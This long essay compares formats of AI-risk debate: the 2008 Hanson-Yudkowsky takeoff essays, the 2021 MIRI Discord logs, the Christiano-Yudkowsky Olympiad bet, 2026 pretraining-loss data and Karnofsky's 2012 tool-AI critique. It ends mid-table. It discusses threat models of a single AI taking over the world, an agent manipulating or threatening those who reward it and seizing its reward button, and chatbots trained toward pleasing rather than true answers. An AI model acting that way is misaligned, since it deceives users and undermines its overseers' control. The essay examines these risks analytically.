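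The old posts contain two standards for judging a model's answers. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote of a finite description covering "all the judgments you would make". Barnett argued from this that an AI with ordinary human judgement should be good enough. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could create, and would need full-fledged moral arguments to decide them. A model that answers today's questions as well as a thoughtful person does may meet the 2007 standard, but its answers are little evidence of whether it would meet the 2008 one.

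Yudkowsky is right in his note that the Outcome Pump has no mind, so its behaviour is not a prediction of what an AI would fail to understand. But the same essay discusses genies of increasing intelligence and compares wishing to programming a chess machine, so readers had reason to take it as a parable about AI.

Barnett's post came up again in LessWrong's annual review in the winter of 2024–25. Barnett hadn't changed his mind, but he wrote that he had been "too careless with my language" and that framing the post as a reply to MIRI had been a mistake. He restated his point without that framing, saying that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to follow its instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, but language models mostly do what their users intend.

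One reviewer thought the whole community, himself included, had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023, and that MIRI's defenders had attacked Barnett for things he never said. Another argued that someone who read the old posts in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who last read them in 2008, and applied this to Yudkowsky too. Seth Herd considered the post extremely important but thought the discussion had made essentially no progress, partly because of Barnett's confrontational tone. He preferred a series of fictional dialogues on the same forum between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. One author wrote both parts, so the dialogues didn't involve people defending their own posts from 2008.

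## How fast will AI take off? A shared blog in 2008 and a chat server in 2021

Yudkowsky has argued for years about how quickly AI would become superintelligent. In 2008 he debated Robin Hanson in alternating essays on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. In 2021 he debated several alignment researchers in live chat on a private Discord server. His view changed fairly little in between, which makes the two formats easier to compare, although he faced different opponents and AI had improved greatly by 2021.

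Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". By about 2000, people on the mailing lists were distinguishing a hard takeoff, which would be sudden, from a soft one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave rough durations: minutes, hours or days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

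In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. He called it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be the fastest economic growth in history, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, meaning how long it will be until takeoff starts, but many readers treated the two as one opinion because Christiano tended to expect both a long wait and a smooth takeoff.

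### Hanson's economy and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Hanson started from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years or so after they industrialised. The doubling time shrank by a factor of 250 at the first transition and about 65 at the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains.

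Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machines could transform the world within a few years of their arrival. They disagreed about whether one project would leave everyone else behind, which they called the question of locality. Hanson expected thousands of firms to improve their machines together by trading, copying and hiring one another's staff, as firms did in the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky thought a small team with one AI might end up in control of everything.

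Hanson's best argument used an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help its staff make better tools, and it plans to keep them secret until they are so good that the company can take over the world. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe the plan. He pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse, had tried to build tools that would speed up toolmaking. Engelbart's work was very influential, but his laboratory never came close to dominating the computer industry.

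Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's engineers would still have ordinary brains. In all of Hanson's examples, he argued, people improve their tools, institutions and knowledge, but not the brains they use to do it. An AI that rewrites its own code also improves its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the growth of the reaction depended on how many further fissions each fission set off.

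A simplified version of Yudkowsky's argument shows why he expected an abrupt result. Suppose an AI finds a way to make itself 1 percent better, and each gain lets it find another *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.9, the gains shrink and add up to only about 10 percent. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth gain is more than a hundred times the first, and the AI is far ahead of everyone else. Steady growth requires *r* to stay very close to 1, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. He called that narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole".

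Hanson wasn't persuaded by this kind of mathematics, because it doesn't establish the value of *r*. He also thought intelligence consists mostly of content, the many separate facts and skills a mind has picked up. If so, no single insight into a mind's design would help very much, and an AI project would have to accumulate its content slowly or buy it from others.

### Alternating essays

The main exchange ran from mid-November to mid-December 2008, with new essays on most days. The format was good for precision because it gave Yudkowsky room to define "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to say what the AI would be able to do by the end. Hanson quantified this in "What Core Argument?", one of the last posts. He guessed that growing from an unimportant AI to one that could take over the world meant about 60 doublings in a week, or one every three hours, which he said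 was far beyond what nearly any specialist would estimate.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could each start a new essay before they had finished discussing the last one, and they spent much of the month on how to argue. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson had once surprised him by suggesting that he check his theory against past growth rates, which he had never thought of doing. Hanson wanted theories already tested on many past cases, while Yudkowsky thought past cases were too different to help and wanted to reason from the causes at work inside an AI.

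The essays didn't reliably get attribution right either. In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson tried to set out his own view and Yudkowsky's side by side. The two had been arguing for weeks in front of the same readers, with no limit on length, yet Yudkowsky replied that the summary did not represent his views. He did so in the comments directly below the post, where its readers could at least see the correction.

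Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in New York. Hanson reported on his blog that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand, and favoured Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He added that the result probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the swing may partly reflect who chose to vote.

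In 2013 MIRI published the essays as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with selected comments, a transcript of the live debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The book saved later readers from having to follow links between dozens of posts, but it didn't bring the two men closer to agreement. Hanson had written in 2008 that when people asked him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, he found little there. Yudkowsky came to call such disputes "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own set of historical comparisons.

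### What GPT-3 did to the old debate

By 2021 there was some evidence. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write essays, translate and do some arithmetic, although its designers had built no separate part for any of these tasks. Yudkowsky counted this in his favor in the first of the Discord logs, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway. He said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in lots of domains, and that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's own position was.

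Yudkowsky has a point about generality. But GPT-3 also learned from an enormous amount of text, and Hanson had predicted roughly this need for a vast stock of content. He was wrong about how AI would get that content, having praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky also thought he had made a mistake in 2008, but he and Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, disagreed about what it was. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes on the logs, describes both views. Yudkowsky thought his argument about recursive self-improvement was correct but beside the point, because Hanson's predictions had failed for much more prosaic reasons. After thirteen years of evidence, he thought he should have argued differently, but he still didn't think he should have been less worried. Ngo thought self-improvement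 was a messier idea than Yudkowsky believed, and harder to apply to real AI systems.

### The Discord server

The conversations with Ngo began on 5 September 2021, with Nate Soares moderating. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky, Beth Barnes and Rob Bensinger joined later. MIRI's list of the logs runs to late November. Bensinger explains in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited and posted the series, with formatting help from Matthew Graves. The logs appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and MIRI's own blog.

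The published text is lightly edited. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited, and moved some messages so that each answer follows its question. Extra timestamps show where they moved messages. Colours separate the two debaters from the observers. Ngo and Soares also wrote running summaries in a Google document, which the editors inserted into the log along with other people's margin comments.

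Hanson and Yudkowsky had needed weeks of essays to identify a crux, but live chat let Ngo ask a short question and get an answer within minutes. Sixteen minutes in, Yudkowsky told him that using AI to solve alignment would require an AI already so well aligned that it would make more sense to use it for something else first. Ngo replied, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

Ngo hoped that AIs would become very good at science before they became dangerous. People could then use them to work on alignment, and the takeoff would in effect be gradual enough to manage. He argued that humans evolved an urge for power because our ancestors had to survive and compete. An AI that had only learned to answer questions and understand the world might lack that urge, even if it were far more capable than us. He saw GPT-3 as mild evidence for this, because it could reason a little without seeming to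 want anything.

Yudkowsky replied that mastering science and manipulating people have too much in common for an AI to do the first without becoming able to do the second. He compared this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but nowhere near able to drive blue ones, which nobody can do. In his view, people who expect otherwise don't know what the two tasks share.

Ngo kept asking how intelligent an AI would have to be to become dangerous, a question an essayist could easily have avoided. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and said he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. This concession was unusual because he normally treats the gap between those two levels as tiny.

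When Ngo asked what science and taking over the world have in common, however, Yudkowsky didn't explain, saying he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anyone. Through chat, the two had found the point their disagreement depended on, but it needed a long and careful explanation, which is difficult to type while somebody waits.

The conversation also produced a few claims that sound testable. Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers", meaning bigger versions of the same kind of network, would not be enough on its own to produce "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but its engineers added much more than layers, so the claim remains untested. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that his theory of intelligence ruled out very little, and that it allowed for an AI to make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing anybody. AI has now made that progress. He can fairly say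 that this is consistent with his theory, though critics can reasonably ask what result would contradict it.

### Reporting what he said

In November 2021, before the logs came out, Yudkowsky added two notes at the top of the first log. One explained that he seems to dodge Ngo's questions in places because he had come with his own points to make. He thought the discussion would have gone better if both had stated their positions at the start, as essay writers usually do.

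In the other note, which was about attribution, Yudkowsky asked readers not to write that his "MAIN idea" or "KEY POINT" was such and such. People had already tried to summarise the dialogue and had trouble. He suggested replacing "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that", and "Eliezer's main scenario for this is" with a statement that in September 2021 he sketched a hypothetical. With these replacements, readers report what they saw him write without guessing which beliefs matter most to him. He said such guesses were often wrong.

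He explained that he argues differently with each person. He gives one set of arguments to someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, and another to someone who accepts that it is but expects alignment to be easy. A stranger who reads only one conversation will think that whatever came up most often is the foundation of his view. He had made the same request in less prominent places, and it hadn't worked.

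It is a sensible rule for quoting people, but it makes cruxes harder to find. If only Yudkowsky may say which of his arguments matter most, his opponents might refute a dozen of them without learning whether he has any reason to change his mind.

Shah dealt with the same problem by sending his summaries to the people concerned so that they could correct mistakes before publication. He wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research for people who didn't have time to read it. He remarked that conversations are harder to summarise than papers. A paper's main claim is in its abstract, but in a chat log it is hard to tell a central premise from a passing joke. Checking a summary with the people concerned takes a day or two and some goodwill. If Hanson had done this in 2008, his attempt to describe Yudkowsky's vision probably would not have failed.

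Some readers also wanted more structure. Issawiki's author found the second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky frustrating because, like the 2008 debate, it spent too long on how to argue and too little on AI. The author credited Soares, the moderator, with identifying the main cruxes, including whether AI that isn't yet frightening could do enough to end the period of danger, and whether people would have a long time to study such AI. The author wished Soares had been more heavy-handed in choosing topics and keeping the debaters to them. This reader's account suggests that the moderator helped the discussion more than the chat software did.

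Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, borrowed the idea for a series of discussions at the end of 2022. In one of them, Christiano debated Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour on Slack. The company published the transcript with a summary above it, so readers could learn what the two disagreed about before reading the messages. The first MIRI log, with the comments below it, is about 180,000 characters long.

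### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano defended gradual progress more directly than Ngo did. "Takeoff Speeds" mainly argues that before anyone builds an extremely useful machine, somebody usually builds a slightly worse one. If an AI could double the economy in a year, a weaker version would already have made its owners a fortune, and rivals would be spending heavily to catch up. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano's position in the chat was that systems like GPT-3 already contained the essential technology, and that people would scale it up over the coming decades with steadily growing effects.

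Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that it would probably arrive as a surprise and quickly become able to save or destroy the world. His side often pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet no chimpanzee has been to the Moon. Christiano answered in his essay that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and so are unlikely to leave such large gains for one lucky project to find.

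### Looking for a bet

Neither man could say exactly what the other's theory predicted for the next few years. When they looked for something to bet on, they found that each had partly misunderstood the other's theory.

Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on the economy, but he didn't expect many programmers to earn $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion until after the dangerous period. Even the bet on growth was awkward, because if Yudkowsky won, Christiano would have to pay him just before the world ended.

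They did better with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. Researchers had proposed an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win a gold medal. In LessWrong comments in November 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more. He seems to have reached that estimate by roughly doubling the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus.

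Christiano at first thought an AI could not win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Within the week, he looked up some old problems and the scores needed for medals, and raised his estimate a good deal, though AI had not improved in that time. He had competed in the Olympiad himself, and he later called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. Having to give a number led him to correct an error that months of argument about takeoff had left uncorrected.

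Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them. The hardest problem meant problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), in which case it meant problem 3. Yudkowsky stayed at 16 percent for gold and made no forecast about the hardest problem.

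Yudkowsky and Christiano bet what Christiano called epistemic credit, not money. If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano did (0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2). If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome slightly more probability than Yudkowsky did (0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1). Christiano had suggested that readers might give Yudkowsky's opinions twice as much weight as his own if the AI won. A commenter thought this far too strong, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

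### July 2025

Systems from Google DeepMind nearly won the bet for Yudkowsky in 2024. AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it. They also took up to three days on some problems. Without that rule and a time limit, people would probably still be arguing about whether Christiano, who had forecast a 4 percent chance, had lost.

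Just before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his criteria for judging the gold forecast on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, under the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The criteria covered many cases he doubted would come up, such as a company reporting its time for each problem but not for each day. In mid-July the market stood at 45 percent. Within days, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had reached gold-medal level.

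| Clause | What the terms required | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | Enough problems solved in full, with no partial credit | Both solved five of six, just enough for gold |
| Built before the contest | Software, computers and settings all fixed beforehand | Both announced results within days, so Christiano's benefit of the doubt applied |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both companies said they kept to the limit |
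| Form of answer | One final proof per problem, in ordinary or formal language | One submission each, in ordinary language |
| Public release | Required by the Grand Challenge, but Yudkowsky rejected this and Christiano didn't insist | Neither model was public |
| Hardest problem (4 percent forecast) | Problem 6, because it was combinatorics | Neither solved it |

Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved to yes. Yudkowsky had won the forecast on gold, and Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem had proved correct in all four years.

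However, Yudkowsky and Christiano had never quite agreed on what event they were predicting. Yudkowsky's 2021 comment referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and suggested testing it on past Olympiad problems that the AI hadn't trained on. Christiano's post quoted the part about capability but left out the suggested test. In 2025 Christiano wrote that letting an AI attempt any past Olympiad was obviously not what they had in mind, and that he would have given that a much higher probability. He also said he hoped Yudkowsky would clarify. The July results satisfied both versions, so they didn't have to settle which one counted. If an AI had first succeeded in November, and only on old problems, each of them could have reasonably claimed to have won.

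### What the medal settled

Christiano had written down in advance how his views would change if he lost. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50. The second change, a larger concession than anyone made in 2008, moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he must have thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not.

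He also listed the bet's limitations. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden advance there wouldn't refute his claim that progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. They had looked for a question more closely related to takeoff but hadn't found one on which they clearly disagreed.

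Another weakness of the bet was that both men considered a gold medal unlikely. One reader suggested finding something that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky replied that the future isn't that easy to predict, and that he would find it very hard to name anything he put at 75 percent and Christiano at 25. A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky on the bet thought most people in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold medal above 16 percent. If so, the medal counts in favour of many people who have no theory of takeoff, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy.

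Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest's problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. On a scale devised by the US team's coach, five problems rated 25 or less and the sixth rated 50. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had five problems that easy. Public models could already solve medium problems sometimes, so the medal was mostly evidence that the new models made fewer mistakes. Christiano had expected any early gold to come in a favourable year and from a system that couldn't do hard combinatorics, which is close to what happened. But he had been thinking of specialised theorem provers, and the systems that won gold were language models.

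By the end, one LessWrong commenter had lost track of which theories the bet was supposed to test. Both forecasters had made precise predictions and accepted the result, but the question they bet on was quite different from the one they cared about.

### What 2026 adds

AI progress has sped up since then, though people disagree about when and why. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found a speed-up on three of four measures of capability. The speed-up came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line.

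On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which included figures that companies normally keep secret. They cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and are given as log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra had taken part in the Discord debates five years earlier.

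The data cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it.

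In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a mundane explanation for the sharp bend in the curve, which might otherwise seem to support Yudkowsky. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it fixed the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power arrived together. gw considered this the hypothesis to beat and thought METR should have included it. The figures fit it quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

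Perplexity also leaves out a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in December and stressed that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's perplexity. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

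In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, or whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. A November 2026 comment by nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers some evidence. He argued that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. He thinks Anthropic may have just adopted the same training methods later. OpenAI pulled ahead for a while and then Anthropic caught up, which looks much more like the copying between firms that Hanson described than like one project leaving the world behind. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that can improve itself without much human help, and the companies may not have reached that point.

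The economy hasn't yet doubled in four years, so Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff remains untested. Forecasters have since built explicit models of takeoff, including those behind AI 2027, but a model of perplexity alone wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This is a problem for Christiano, who expected AI's effects to grow predictably as companies scaled it up, and for anyone hoping to use the curve to settle a bet about what AI will be able to do next.

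## An outsider's long critique on a forum: Holden Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute, 2012

On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long post on LessWrong explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Many of the institute's supporters read the forum, yet the post reached 329 points, more than twice the score of either official reply. By 2016 Karnofsky had come to advocate spending money on the dangers of AI, but he credits the forum debate with very little of that change.

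Karnofsky had followed the subject for years. In a blog post about the institute's annual conference, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors. The next year he argued about it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and they made the transcript public (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). He posted the full critique only on LessWrong because he thought everyone who would care about it would see it there.

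### Karnofsky's objections

Before anyone built a superintelligence, the institute wanted to work out a goal that such a machine could safely pursue. It called a machine with such a goal a Friendly AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) supposed that the institute had finished this work and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a faulty definition of "secure".

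Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant". This prediction is less precise than the number makes it look, since two people in 2050 could disagree about whether it had come true.

Most of the later argument was about tools and agents. Karnofsky described two programs that both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps works as a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act.

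The institute had already discussed "oracles", AIs that answer questions, but Karnofsky thought it always pictured them as agents, either locked in a box or given a desire to be helpful. His tool would have no desires, so it might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to trick anyone. People could also use it to work out how to make a safe agent, much as Richard Ngo hoped nine years later to use AI for alignment research. Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

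### What a tool would have to compute

In June, Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "show me the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to build. He argued that a general tool would need to understand what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, find good plans and explain them. In the sketch Karnofsky gave in his conversation with Tallinn, the program loops through all possible actions and reports the best.

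No computer could do that for hard problems. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10^20 versions, and a machine checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. A real tool has to take shortcuts, so the plan it displays depends on its shortcuts as well as on the user's wishes. Yudkowsky's own example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, although anyone can check a proposed solution in seconds.

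Other plans are hard to check. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user can ask why, but nobody can verify the answer. Programmers could program the tool to favor plans that people understand, but then it has to predict how people will react to what it tells them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, although the tool did nothing but answer.

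This example doesn't show that every tool would manipulate people. Karnofsky had specified that the tool's explanations would follow a fixed procedure, with no goal of its own. He tried to illustrate this in the comments with AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would change the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means.

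Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, and that its internal models might not contain anything a person would recognise as an object, in which case there would be nothing readable to print. He also doubted that "What will be its effect?" has a neutral answer. A plan to rescue a grandmother from a fire might destroy her music collection, and a program that has no information about her love of music might not mention the loss. Nor could the program list every effect, because it would never finish.

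Karnofsky thought ordinary software already handled such problems. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't think like a person but displays its predictions in a way people can understand. Yudkowsky answered that the winner of Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings had blended 107 algorithms, and that nobody could easily explain its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good displays for this purpose, but neither man had checked. Karnofsky also asked for examples of real software where testing had failed and proof in advance was necessary. One commenter suggested cryptography and the Space Shuttle's navigation code. Another then listed ways that provably secure cryptography fails on real computers, a point similar to Karnofsky's first objection.

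By the end, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. But they had at least identified what they disagreed about, which was whether the methods that make ordinary software understandable would still work on a very general AI.

### Why people let tools act

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that a programmer that reckless wouldn't use the institute's theory either, so the sensible precaution was security. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, the institute's director, Muehlhauser (2012), thought the danger would remain even if the first six teams built only tools, because the seventh might build an agent. He told a commenter that a ban was hopeless because AI research needs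 only "a few computers". This is no longer true of the most capable systems, which need enormous data centres.

A systems administrator who commented on the critique described how people come to let programs act on their own without any desire for power. When he automates a task, he first writes a program that answers a question. Once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible, because he has other work to do. He had learned from many errors how to stop such programs from making a mess, but they still surprised him. Yudkowsky gave similar examples. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell far too quickly for anyone to approve each order.

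Karnofsky also ended his own proposal by writing that "more automation may be called for" once people were confident that the program reliably produced safe policies.

For a while, AI developed in a way that neither side had predicted. In a 2023 EA Forum discussion of whether anyone could yet judge the tool prediction, one commenter called both camps fairly wrong. Language models were far more general than the tool camp had predicted, but they did almost nothing unless someone asked. Companies then gave the same models the ability to act. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes reasoning and agents as additions to one branch of technology that began with the first GPT models.

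Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separate. In a typical coding agent, the model writes a command and an ordinary program runs it, and the user can make that program ask for permission every time. But a user who has approved a hundred harmless commands is tempted to stop reading them, as the systems administrator would have expected. The claim that a tool has no reason to mislead has turned out to be less accurate. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward pleasing answers over true ones, even if the chatbot can only talk.

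Karnofsky's argument for experiment has held up best. Developers built today's systems by trying things and fixing what went wrong, without first proving them safe. The institute would reply that this works only while the mistakes are survivable, and Karnofsky doesn't really answer that in his critique.

### What the forum contributed

Karnofsky sent a draft to the people he was criticising, and Muehlhauser's comment on it appears at the top of the published post. Muehlhauser agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". He put the tool argument in the second group. So readers knew from the first paragraph which complaints the institute accepted. Nine other people reviewed the draft, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

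With no limit on length, Karnofsky could define a tool, distinguish it from an oracle and answer three objections in advance, but the length also made the discussion hard to follow. Within three hours a reader had split the critique into five separate posts, explaining in one of them, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), that each objection deserved its own discussion. Five days later, *Tools versus agents* (2012) described asking a tool to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Anyone can choose between those, but the choice becomes difficult when the plans are too long for the reader to tell which is which.

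Yudkowsky's reply was also long. One reader reduced it to a page of bullet points. After Yudkowsky approved the summary, someone asked whether he had written ten times more than he needed to.

LessWrong's users gave the post a high score despite its hostile conclusion, though they may not have agreed with it, since the site had no separate agreement vote until 2022. One commenter was "blown away" by how well Karnofsky had anticipated his audience. Richard Loosemore, whom Yudkowsky had banned from SL4 in 2006, commented under the same post that Karnofsky hadn't gone far enough, and got a much colder reception. One reader upvoted his comment, then reversed the vote because Loosemore had made serious accusations without links. Both critics addressed the same target in the same venue, so the difference in reception probably came from their manner and their history with the readers.

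The organisational complaints got the clearest answers. Karnofsky had pointed to a theft of about $118,000 in a year when the institute's budget was $541,000. Muehlhauser replied with a long list of reforms he had started before the critique appeared, including shared bank monitoring and a donor database. He said that many of them came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky also commented, and Muehlhauser took him to mean that the institute's troubles were due only to lack of money. The two discovered the misunderstanding when they talked in person, and Yudkowsky then corrected it in the thread.

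A misattribution in Yudkowsky's main reply remains uncorrected. He had written that Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, came to realise after talking to the institute's staff that AIXI would kill its users and seize its own reward button. A reader emailed Hutter, who answered that he had never said this and that these were mostly open questions. Yudkowsky encouraged the reader to publish the exchange, and suggested that his own memory or Hutter's might be at fault. Another commenter found a passage in Hutter's book warning that a very intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, so the claim wasn't absurd. But the post has no note about the dispute, so only people who read far into the comments will learn that Hutter denies the claim.

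Karnofsky had said from the start that comments were unlikely to change his mind, because he would be swamped if many people each spent a few minutes writing them. He promised instead to read up to 50,000 words that the institute had officially approved, and it submitted 13,940. Some readers found Muehlhauser's part disappointing, and one compared the critique to an intriguing short story and the reply to a dry paper. Karnofsky still answered in the threads that summer, and in September he added links to both main replies at the top of his post.

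### What changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the alignment problem seriously. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that in 2012 he had assumed that any really important subject has experts, and that if the experts ignored the institute, they must have strong counterarguments. The tool argument was his best guess at those counterarguments.

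So the crux was why the experts were silent. Karnofsky mentioned the lack of impressive endorsements in his critique, but well below the tool argument, and Yudkowsky concentrated on tools. Even if Yudkowsky had answered the tool argument perfectly, Karnofsky could still have suspected that the experts had some other objection.

| What influenced him | Public or private | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
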